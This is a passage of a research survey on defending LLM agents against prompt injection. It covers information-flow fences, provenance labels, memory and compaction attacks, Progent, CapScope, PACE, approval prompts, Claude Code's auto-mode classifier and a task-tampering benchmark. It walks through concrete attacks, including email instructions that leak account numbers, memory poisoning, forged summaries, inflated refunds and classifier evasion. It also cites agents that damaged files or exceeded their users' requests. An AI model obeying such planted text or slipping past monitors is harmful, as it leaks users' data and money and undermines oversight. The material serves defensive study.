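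The basic definition of this comparison can miss a leak. Suppose the reference agent accepts a guess at a secret number and replies only whether the guess is right, while an injection makes the real agent send the number itself. An attacker could tell any two numbers apart on the reference agent by guessing one of them, so the two agents count as equally secure under the basic definition. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rejects this case, and the fence proof satisfies it.

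### The summarizer with and without a fence

Dongol's main example is an agent that summarizes an email for Alice. Its plan is to look up Alice's account number, read the email and show her a summary. The agent can also fetch web pages, but this plan doesn't include that step. An attacker wrote the email and included an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's site, with the account number in the URL.

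| Step | Reference agent | Real agent, no fence | Real agent, fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the account number | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it |
| Read the email | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it, and the monitor withdraws web fetch |
| Obey the email | Never happens | Fetches the attacker's page | Tries to fetch the page, and the monitor refuses |
| Show the summary | Shows it | Shows it | Shows it |
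| What the attacker sees | Nothing | The account number | Nothing |

A tester can check for a leak by running the agent twice with the same email and two different account numbers. Without the fence, the attacker's site receives a different address each time. The reference agent sends the attacker nothing in either run, so the injection causes the leak and the unfenced agent is not relatively secure. The attacker sees nothing in either run when the fence is in place.

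### The fence theorem

The theorem generalizes the example to every plan. The agent is relatively secure if all of the following hold:

- Something trusted fixes the plan before the agent reads untrusted content, and a trusted interpreter runs it.
- The monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call, no later than the first untrusted read.
- Nothing gives those tools back during the run.
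- Each injected instruction that the model obeys is a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. When it obeys can't depend on the user's secrets or on the monitor's answers, though the contents of the injected call can include any secret in the agent's memory.
- The run ends. For a run that may go on forever, the model must not be able to keep obeying injections without ever returning to the plan.

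The result also assumes that the attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that reach them, but not their timing or which requests the monitor refuses. A difference in the number of messages doesn't count as a leak by itself. All tool calls and untrusted reads must go through the monitor.

The proof matches the two agents step by step. If the real agent follows the plan, the reference agent takes the same step. If it obeys an injection, the monitor silently refuses the call and the reference agent waits. The attacker therefore sees the same calls from both. Dongol checked the whole theory in about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant.

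The theorem doesn't require the model to recognize an attack, so it fits the assumption that detectors fail. But the designer has to list the tools an injection can call. If a deceived model could call any of the agent's tools, the list has to include every tool that could send data to the attacker. The monitor doesn't distinguish planned calls from injected ones, so after the first untrusted read the agent can't use those tools for planned calls either.

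This suits the summarizer but not an assistant that has to answer the emails it reads. That assistant needs an exception, such as being allowed to send a message once a person has approved that exact message. Comparing the agent with the reference agent won't reveal the lost function, because both run under the same monitor and lose the same tools. Even a monitor that refuses every call would be relatively secure, so designers have to measure task success separately.

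### Why a late fence leaks

Dongol tested three plans in which the agent makes a call that locks its own tool for sending messages. The plans differ only in the order of the steps.

| Order of steps | When an injected message can get out | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Read email, read secret, lock | Between reading the email and the lock | The secret, and anything already in memory |
| Read email, lock, read secret | Between reading the email and the lock | Anything already in memory |
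| Lock, read email, read secret | Never | Nothing |

Locking the tool just before the agent reads the secret is not always enough. The agent may already hold private data from an earlier session, and an injected call can send that data as soon as the agent has read the email.

The idea of relative security comes from research on Spectre, an attack on processors that run instructions ahead of time. A programmer can stop Spectre from leaking data by placing a barrier just before the instruction that would leak it. A prompt injection supplies the tool call that leaks data, and the model can make that call any time after reading the injection, so the barrier has to come before the read.

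Restoring a withdrawn tool while untrusted content is still in the context reopens the leak. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent runs in a loop, reading a private report and then an email each day. Each new report restores the agent's permission to send messages, while the previous day's email is still in the context. The model can then follow instructions in the old email and send the new report to the attacker. The fix is to restore the tool only in a fresh session, after clearing everything the model retains from untrusted content.

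### What the theorem leaves out

The largest gap is that many agents have no fixed plan. A coding agent like Codex chooses every call after reading the last result, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. A fence would still be useful for such an agent, because the monitor blocks any call to a withdrawn tool, whatever led the model to make it. But the theorem gives no assurance about the remaining tools.

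The theorem also doesn't cover hijacking that leaks no data. An agent could be relatively secure and still follow an injection that deletes files or cancels a meeting, because neither action reveals anything to the attacker. A designer therefore has to include tools that delete or change things among those withdrawn after an untrusted read.

The condition that each injection is a single call also matters. An injection that can run several steps could replace the text of a planned reply with a secret and let the plan send it. The fence wouldn't stop this, because the plan itself makes the call that leaks the secret. Dongol proves that a fence is still enough if the agent discards whatever the injected steps wrote and the fence covers reads as well as calls. Reads matter because an injection could make the agent open one of two attacker pages depending on a secret, and an attacker who runs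 the server would see which page it opened.

The proof also excludes tools whose answer depends on the request. An attacker who runs a search engine, for example, could read a private query and tailor the results to it. The theorem doesn't cover teams of agents or mistakes in the original plan either.

Dongol applied the theorem to the GitHub attack that led an agent to publish private data in a pull request. Withdrawing the pull-request tool when the agent reads an issue prevents the leak. But the user had asked the agent to deal with open issues, which may require a pull request, and withdrawing the tool would block that too.

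### Wrong labels and pasted text

All these defenses depend on the first label each piece of data receives. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that none of the systems they surveyed specifies well enough how to assign it. Microsoft's framework requires developers to label each source, and it treats the output of any tool they forget to label as trusted and public. A single unlabeled web tool would let a stranger's text through without restrictions. Microsoft is considering making unlabeled tools untrusted by default, which would be safer but would block more legitimate work at first.

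Simple rules can also give the wrong label. GitHub's connector labels everything from private repositories as trusted and private, and everything from public ones as untrusted and public. This is a sensible default, but an employee might copy a customer's bug report into a private repository, where the connector would label it trusted.

A banking task in Costa and colleagues' tests has a similar problem. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions but treated the amounts as trusted, and the agent changed the password because one amount was large. The sender chooses the amount, so a stranger could probably trigger the same change.

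Zheng and colleagues show how much their checker depends on keeping sources separate. It distinguishes four sources: the user's request, workflow instructions, tool descriptions, and data the agent finds while working. When they merged all four into one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 94% of the 3,823 events it should have refused. A large effect is unsurprising because they built the checker's rules around separate sources, but the size of the failure shows that an accurate checker can't make up for inaccurate labels.

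Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a prompt injection classifier has passed it, but warn that this can weaken the guarantee. If every classifier can be evaded, relabelling removes the guarantee, because any text that gets past the classifier becomes trusted.

Pasted text is harder to handle. FIDES and most similar systems trust the user's message, so a stranger's email becomes trusted when the user copies it into the request. A program may be able to tell that the user pasted some text, but not whether the user wrote it. Zheng and colleagues take no permissions from pasted text, which is safer.

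### Stored memory

Untrusted text can get past a defense if an agent saves it to memory. In an attack that Johann Rehberger published in 2024, a web page led ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory. ChatGPT loaded the instruction into every later conversation and followed it by adding to each answer an image whose address contained the user's messages.

Dongol modeled this attack with a fence that withdraws image loading after the agent reads a web page and restores it in each new session. The fence fails because it doesn't count loading the memory as an untrusted read, so image loading is still available after the old instruction returns from memory in a new session.

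Treating the memory as untrusted restores the protection, but the agent then loses the restricted tools whenever it loads its memory, which may be at the start of every session. A designer could instead save each entry's label with it, and load only the trusted entries when the agent needs those tools.

### Labels and permissions lost in compressed contexts

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, the harness has a model summarize the earlier turns and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. The harness inserted the summary as a message from the user each time.

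This undermines defenses that derive an agent's permissions from the user's request. One such system, Progent, uses a model to turn the request into a list of permitted tools and arguments, which ordinary code enforces. Fei and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a banking agent about spending in March. A transaction's description contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because answering the question doesn't require one. The harness then compacts the session, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. At the next request, Progent treats the summary as the user's words and permits one transfer to the attacker.

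The attack can work even when the summary contains no instruction. In another test, the user had stated which account to pay, and an attacker's notice gave a different account as plain information. When the user later asked the agent to pay the rent, policies derived from the summary accepted the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies derived from the user's words never accepted it.

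Progent normally writes its policy once, at the first request, which would avoid this problem. Fei and colleagues modified it to write a new policy for each request, because the agent completed only 12% of later tasks with a single policy, compared with 68% with per-request policies. The failure therefore affects the modified version, but the original is of little use in long sessions.

Better summaries help only partly. Leading models usually marked injected instructions as suspicious, but rarely marked a false account number written as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any system that has only the text to go on:

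P(accept genuine) − P(accept forged) ≤ TV

The left side is how much more often the system accepts a value from a genuine record than from a forged one. TV is the total variation distance between what the system reads in the two cases, the same measure of overlap as in Pant and colleagues' theorem. If an attacker perfectly copies the format and typical values of genuine records, TV is 0 and the system accepts forgeries as often as genuine records.

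Fei and colleagues solve this by giving the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent reads the summary, while the policy writer receives only the user's original messages. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives and copies it unchanged through every compaction. Before Progent writes a policy, a program checks that all the messages are present, unaltered and in order. If the check fails, the agent gets no permissions.

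In 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions with this protection, no attacker's action succeeded. Eight attacks designed to defeat the protection also failed. It doesn't help with text the user pasted, because that text counts as the user's own. It also can't distinguish a forged invoice from a genuine one when the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the invoice names, unless the operator can authenticate the invoice's source.

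Provenance labels can disappear in the same way. A model writes the summary after reading the whole context, so under the lattice rule the summary should have the context's combined label. If the harness labels it as an ordinary user message instead, it will treat untrusted text as trusted, and the agent regains its fenced tools. Microsoft is considering rules that would relax labels after compaction, so that one untrusted issue doesn't restrict the agent for the rest of a long run. Relaxing them is safe only if nothing an attacker wrote could have influenced the summary. A harness can ensure this by starting a fresh session from only the user's authenticated messages, but the agent then loses everything it learned from what it read.

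## Checking each tool call and asking a person to approve it

Labels protect an agent only if a runtime monitor, the code that allows or denies each tool call, checks them before the call runs. The quality of the monitor's policy limits how well it can protect the agent. Many designs leave the hardest decisions to a person, who is asked to approve the call.

### What a monitor has to guarantee

In 1972 James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that controls programs' access to protected resources. It must check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify. Narisetty and colleagues apply these requirements to AI agents.

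A monitor can miss calls if an agent has several ways to act. Progent, a monitor from researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, can run as a proxy between an agent and its external tools, but then it can't check tools built into the agent. A monitor can also approve a command without knowing everything the command will do. For example, a coding agent's test command runs whatever code the project's files contain, so the command should still run in a sandbox.

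Attackers may try to change the monitor's settings. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) cites a 2025 vulnerability in the code editor Cursor, where an injection made the agent create a configuration file and the attacker was then able to run code remotely. Designers therefore have to keep the monitor's policy where the agent's tools can't write to it.

Code that compares a few values is easy to verify. The policy needs checking too, and Narisetty and colleagues note that this is harder when a language model writes the policy.

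### A rule for a payment tool

In Progent, a rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids matching calls. A rule for paying household bills might look like this:

```
allow send_money when {
    recipient in ["landlord", "power company"]
    and amount <= 500
}
```

The monitor allows a payment of $480 to the landlord. It blocks a payment of $480 to anyone else because no rule matches it, and it also blocks a payment of $900 to the landlord. "Forbid" rules take priority over "allow" rules. After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so the agent can continue the rest of its task.

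An attacker can't get past this rule with persuasive text, because the monitor checks only the recipient and the amount. But the rule applies to each call separately, so an injection could still cause ten payments of $480 to the landlord. Preventing that requires a monitor that keeps a running total.

### How Progent works

Few users would write such rules for every request, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week".

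1. The policy-writing model reads the request and the list of tools. It allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes adding the tools for reading email, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice". The policy model proposes allowing Slack messages only to that name. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
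4. One of the recent messages contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to an outside address. If this deceives the policy model into proposing an email tool, Progent treats the proposal as another widening that needs approval.
5. Without that approval, the monitor blocks the attempt to forward the inbox. The agent then posts the summary.

To tell widening from narrowing, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a tool call that the new policy P′ would allow and the old policy P would not. If there is none, then

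A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink. A deceived policy model could still narrow the policy so much that the user's task fails.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Progent maintained the agent's task success, both with and without attacks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The AgentDojo tests excluded two attacks that try to make the agent prefer a particular hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop an attacker from influencing a choice among permitted options.

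| Treatment of policy changes | Attack success on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| Initial policy only, no changes | 2.5% |
| Every change accepted automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the initial policy and every widening | 0% |

### When a model widens the policy after reading untrusted text

The 1.0% result comes from a setting that accepted every widening of the policy, to represent a careless user, so the solver's check prevented nothing. The result depended on the policy model not adding the tools the attacker needed, so it partly measures how well GPT-4o resisted AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

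*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that a malicious tool result could lead Progent to relax its restrictions. Progent reduces this risk by having a model decide whether the policy needs an update before the model sees the tool's result. But if the model decides that an update is needed, it reads the result to write the update.

Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the policy model, including an automated search, and attack success rose only marginally. A small independent test by Narisetty and colleagues found no increase from an adaptive attack. But a designer who assumes that attackers can evade any detector should assume that they can deceive the policy model too. Protection then comes from the initial policy and from whoever approves changes to it.

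Refusing every request to widen the policy is the safest automatic setting, but it would stop the agent from doing Alice's tasks because the initial policy allows only the search. Asking a person to approve the changes keeps those tasks possible. Only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval, so the number of prompts may be manageable. The person still has to distinguish a tool that Alice's email legitimately requires from one that an attacker requested by email. The 0% result depends on the assumption that the reviewer would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients or approve a malicious address.

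### Policies that people write

Nothing the agent reads can change a policy that a person wrote in advance. Progent lets an organization set permanent rules that take priority over the model's, such as a ban on sending customer records to outsiders. On ASB, hand-written rules reduced attack success from 3.9% to zero. But Shi and colleagues knew which tools were trustworthy when they wrote those rules.

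Ordinary users do less well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software experience. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, a second relied on a model's review, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

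The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group asked to approve each action. The group with rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. So the main problem was that people avoided deciding in advance and then approved too much. An earlier user study, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), found that people often gave agents too much or too little access to their data.

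### Policies fixed by the user's request

Another approach is to have a model write the policy from the user's request and freeze it before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. CapScope, a system by Bouras and colleagues, does this for coding agents. The policy model receives the request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It proposes which files the agent may read or change and which commands it may run. Ordinary code then turns the proposal into a fixed upper limit on the agent's permissions for the whole task.

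CapScope also gives each agent in a team its own permissions within that limit. Suppose a user asks the team to fix failing login tests. One agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has planted text in the test output with an instruction to change the key that signs login tokens. The agent that reads the instruction can run tests but can't edit code, so the monitor blocks the change. A single policy for the whole team would have to allow code edits, because the fix requires them.

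Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs, planting the same request in five kinds of places, such as a source comment or the test output.

| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the user can do | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of banned actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
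| CapScope, one policy per agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of banned actions made almost no difference, because the attacks used actions that would be normal in another task, such as writing to a project file. Under CapScope, the model still attempted the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, so the drop in successful attacks came mostly from the monitor, not from a more cautious model. The model probably spent much of the extra time retrying after refusals.

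All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that coding agents load automatically. An attack can still succeed if an agent has broader permissions than its job needs, or if injected text leads the coordinating agent to request extra permissions for a helper. In both cases, the permissions can't exceed the limit for the whole task. That limit can be too tight. In two of the seven failed repairs, it left out permission to edit the code that needed fixing. The tests used one model and a fixed set of attacks, and didn't cover malicious file names, which the policy model reads.

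### Policies that depend on where each argument came from

A policy can allow the right tool and still let an attacker choose its target. Zheng and colleagues' system prevents this by restricting each argument of a tool call to values from one kind of source. In their example of the PDFs and the GitHub issue, the PDFs may supply the text of the issue but not the name of the repository. This restriction also keeps the agent from accidentally using a table heading as the repository name.

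Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, combine this idea with permissions derived from the request. Just before a call runs, their monitor freezes its arguments and looks up where each one came from. It then makes two checks:

- The authority check works out what the call would do and compares that with permissions derived only from the user's authenticated request. These can limit the resource, the arguments, the total budget and how long the permission lasts.
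- The path check looks for any recorded route by which untrusted or secret data could have influenced an unsafe call. If it finds one, it proposes a way to cut the route, usually by blocking the call.

On AgentDojo with GPT-5.6 Luna, PACE reduced the success rate of the strongest group of attacks from 100% to 8%, while task success fell only from 74% to 72%. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for attacks on 30 AgentDojo cases whose goals lay outside the user's authority. The search succeeded in 21 cases without a defense and in none with PACE. With so few cases, its true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%.

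However, Li and colleagues got these results with a version of PACE that can run a call the path check has blocked, if the authority check accepts it. The results don't apply to the version with the strongest guarantee, which never runs such a call. The looser rule is probably there for practical reasons. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with another model, the path check alone cut task success from 77% to 14%, because useful calls often depend on untrusted data. With the authority check alone, task success was 65%. Each check on its own stopped every attack in that test. So the evidence supports checking authority, but it doesn't show that an agent can do useful work under the stricter guarantee.

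### Approving a tool and approving an exact call

Every kind of policy leaves some calls for the user to decide. The scope of the user's approval then matters as much as whether they give it.

Dongol gives the example of an agent that reads an email, asks Alice to approve a reply, and then sends it. The agent also has private data in memory that it isn't supposed to send. Suppose Alice's approval unlocks the sending tool for one message, whatever that message contains. An attacker emails the agent an instruction to send the private data, and the model obeys after Alice approves her reply but before the agent sends it. The monitor allows the message, and the attacker gets the data. That message uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks Alice's reply.

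The leak is much smaller if Alice approves the exact message, because the monitor then allows the injected call only if the private data happens to be identical to the approved reply.

| | Private data differs from the reply | Private data is the same as the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Injected call | Blocked | Allowed |
| Planned reply | Allowed | Blocked, because the approval has gone |
| What the attacker receives | The reply | The reply |
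| When it arrives | At the planned step | One step early |

One copy of the reply arrives whether or not the private data matches it, so an attacker who sees only the messages and their order learns nothing. But an attacker who can measure the timing learns whether there was a match. This reveals almost nothing about a long random password, which would hardly ever match. It could matter if the private data has only a few possible values, such as "yes" or "no".

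Exact approval works only if the call that runs is the one the user saw. The monitor should therefore store the arguments before it shows the prompt, and ask again if anything changes.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment by the company provides better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

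Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. But other evidence suggests that people do stop reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also approved repeatedly out of fatigue and pressure to deliver, so a long record of approvals doesn't show that a user trusts the agent.

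People did much better in Yan's study, where the group that approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the excessive ones. One likely reason is that more than a third of the actions were excessive, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Real attacks are usually rare, so Anthropic's test is probably closer to daily use in this respect.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

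Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to make most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them within the project need no check. For most other actions, a quick filter checks the proposed call, and a slower model reviews whatever the filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. Instructions injected into those pages and files therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent can't argue for its own actions. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

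The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the 1,053 testers, far more than the testers did. It raised false alarms on only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

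The classifier is also a content detector, because it reads each tool call and classifies it as harmful or harmless. An attacker who controls the agent controls the text of the call. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, the classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Auto-review, a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, let 5.8% of attacks through in a separate test with GPT-5.6 Sol. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code also got past auto mode.

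Auto mode has "hard denies", categories such as data theft that the classifier should never approve. But the classifier must recognize that an action falls in one of these categories, so hard denies are weaker than a network rule that blocks every unapproved destination. A classifier may well be better than a tired user, especially at catching mistakes the agent makes without an attacker's influence. But if attackers can evade every detector, the classifier doesn't limit the damage they can do.

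Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment suggests that these reviews will help only if they are rare enough for people to pay attention.

### Which actions deserve a prompt

More approval prompts can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes less careful with each request, and finds that sending that reviewer every risky action can lead to worse results than sending fewer. It did not study real reviewers, but its result fits the decline that Anthropic measured.

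Designers should therefore let the monitor settle as many cases as it can. It can allow actions that are easy to undo and stay within the user's own files, and refuse actions that the task never needs. A prompt makes sense for an action that meets all of these conditions:

- It is hard to reverse, or it sends money or data to someone else.
- The user might legitimately want it, so a fixed rule can't decide.
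- The user can judge it from facts that the monitor can show.

Asking the user for approval makes sense when the agent tries to pay a new recipient or requests wider permissions. The user can't tell what an unfamiliar script will do, so a sandbox is better protection than an approval request in that case.

Asking a person to approve a whole plan instead of each step may also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern quality rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans.

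### What the prompt should show

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what people need to see when approving an agent's action. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. An injection makes the agent copy the full invoice records into `report.csv`, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are correct, so an approval prompt that shows only this step looks fine.

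They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different prompt. Every participant judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
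| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

More information clearly helped. The benefit of organizing it around the consequence is less certain, because after statistical adjustment the result could be anywhere from 20 percentage points better than the full log to 4 points worse. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

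Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the user's original restriction, showing the exact action as the monitor recorded it, stating its overall effect in one sentence, and linking that sentence to the evidence. The agent's own description shouldn't appear as fact, because an injection could have shaped it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user could undo the action. A prompt for a payment might then read:

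> Pay $480 to account 2210? You asked the agent to pay your rent. This account number came from an email, and you have never paid it before. You may not be able to get the money back.

The user can check the account number against the lease, which is more reliable than judging whether the request looks suspicious.

If the monitor has already determined that an action breaks the user's instructions, it should block the action instead of asking a person to approve it. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitor this way with one agent, the share of runs with an unsafe result fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor also blocked actions whose history it couldn't fully trace, which slightly reduced the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed.

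## Harm done through actions the agent is allowed to take

A monitor can easily refuse a payment the user never asked for, but it has much less evidence of an attack when the user did ask for a payment and an attacker changed only the amount. This attack needs no extra tool and no step outside the plan, so access limits and most checks on actions don't stop it.

### The inflated refund

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an online marketplace. The marketplace's operator asks its agent to resolve a dispute about a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorizes $899.99. The buyer, who can submit evidence in the dispute, claims $1,074.99 and cites an invented policy that adds $175 for repairs. If the agent believes the buyer, it still uses the refund tool as planned, pays the right person and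 closes the dispute, but the operator loses $175.

This is task tampering, in which an injection corrupts a value or decision in the user's own task without giving the agent a new task. The planted text may contain no instruction. A false statement about company policy looks like ordinary evidence, so Zhang and colleagues define the attack by the source's authority instead of the text's wording. Text counts as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. If the company had only asked why the buyer wanted a refund, the buyer would be the proper source for the answer, and a lie would be misinformation, not an injection.

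### The Amazon benchmark

Zhang and colleagues at Amazon published a benchmark of 90 such cases in November 2026. The agent works as a company's office assistant, as a maintenance bot for an open-source project, or as a judge of marketplace disputes. The attacker is a legitimate participant, such as a vendor or a buyer. They can write only where that role normally writes, and they don't know what the user will ask. Every request names a record or procedure that settles the decision, so the agent can always find the right answer.

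Each case has up to 18 attacks that give different reasons for the same harmful outcome, plus one that combines several reasons. The team ran all 1,433 attacks on five models, with each of seven defenses and with no defense. The models were DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

DRIFT uses a model to delete suspected injections from tool results before the agent reads them. It can also check each call against a planned sequence of tools and a checklist of arguments. *ARGUS* (2026) allows an action only if the user's request, or content it classifies as harmless, supports that action.

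| Defense | Attack success | Task success, no attack | Task success, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% |
| DRIFT, injection remover only | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| DRIFT, remover and call checks | 7.0% | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
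| ARGUS | 9.8% | 78.9% | 69.8% |

The benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, so the 17% rate without a defense is not directly comparable to the higher rates that adaptive attackers reached against other defenses. The benchmark also pairs each attack with a task in which the agent makes the decision the attack targets, so 17% is not the share of dishonest documents that would succeed in ordinary use.

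Progent's small advantage over no defense could be chance, since the margin of error runs from 4 points better to 0.6 points worse. CaMeL had by far the lowest attack success, probably partly because the agent completed only about one task in eight. Zhang and colleagues adapted each published system to their own agent and wrote CaMeL's policies themselves, so the original systems might do better or worse.

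### Why rules about tools rarely blocked these calls

Progent's policy starts from the user's request. A refund request requires the refund tool, so the policy has to allow it. The correct amount appears only when the agent reads the order record. A rule could then limit the refund to that amount, but only if the policy specified that the amount must come from the order record and not from the buyer's evidence.

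Zhang and colleagues counted the harmful calls that agents attempted with GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and how many of them each defense blocked. Progent blocked 8 of 116, and the full version of DRIFT blocked 3 of 57. All 11 blocks came from checks on arguments, because every attack used a tool that the task needed and so passed the checks on tool choice. DRIFT's call checks therefore added almost no security to its remover, while task success without attacks fell by nine percentage points.

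### What the injection remover caught and missed

Attacks succeeded less often against the remover than against any other defense that kept task success above 90%. The remover works before the agent reads the planted text and leaves the agent's tools unchanged, so it seldom interferes with legitimate work. With the two models above, it deleted all the planted text in 53–58% of runs and removed legitimate content in fewer than 5%.

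Its success depended on what the planted text was about. Zhang and colleagues sorted the attacks by the belief each one tries to change.

| What the attacker misrepresents | In the refund case | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, remover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | A direct request for the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | An invented repair policy | 21.2% | 5.4% |
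| The consequences | A warning of trouble if the refund is smaller | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | A claim that the system can't pay less | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | A claim that the recorded amount is incomplete | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The facts | A false authorized total | 18.6% | 12.1% |
| Several of these | A combination | 21.8% | 14.0% |

The remover deleted 78–85% of the direct requests in full, but only 26–34% of the false facts and misread records, which look like the information the agent was looking for in the document. Agents believed the ones that got through about as often as they did with no defense.

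Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the attacks to make them harder to detect, and the remover's results barely changed. But they optimized the rewriting against a separate probe, a detector that read the item containing the attack but not the user's request. They never used the remover's own verdicts, and they optimized for avoiding detection, not for making the attack work. The test therefore doesn't show that the remover resists an adaptive attacker. The remover is itself a content detector, so a designer can't treat 6.6% as a limit.

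Even with fixed attacks, an attacker who can try several is more likely to succeed. When each case faced about 15 single-reason attacks, at least one succeeded against the average model in roughly 32 of the 90 cases with the remover, compared with 51 without a defense.

### Harms that consist only of text

An agent can also do harm without making a wrong tool call. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a summary of a $500 invoice. Planted text makes the agent report a total of $50. The agent has only written the summary the user asked for, and checking the names or order of its tool calls can't establish that the summary is correct.

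In 38 of the Amazon cases, the harm is in free text, such as an email or a note on a dispute. Without a defense, attacks succeeded in 19.2% of runs on these cases and in 15.5% of runs on cases where the harm is a wrong tool or a discrete value, such as an amount. The margins of error are too wide to say which kind is easier to attack, but free text is clearly not a minor exception.

Sometimes the program that displays an agent's answer adds to the harm. Chang and colleagues cite an attack on a command-line assistant in which a spreadsheet cell led the model to put control characters in its answer. The Mac's terminal program interpreted them and sent customer data out in a network lookup. A monitor on tool calls would have had nothing to check. A designer can fix this by removing control characters before displaying an answer, but this won't correct a false total in the text.

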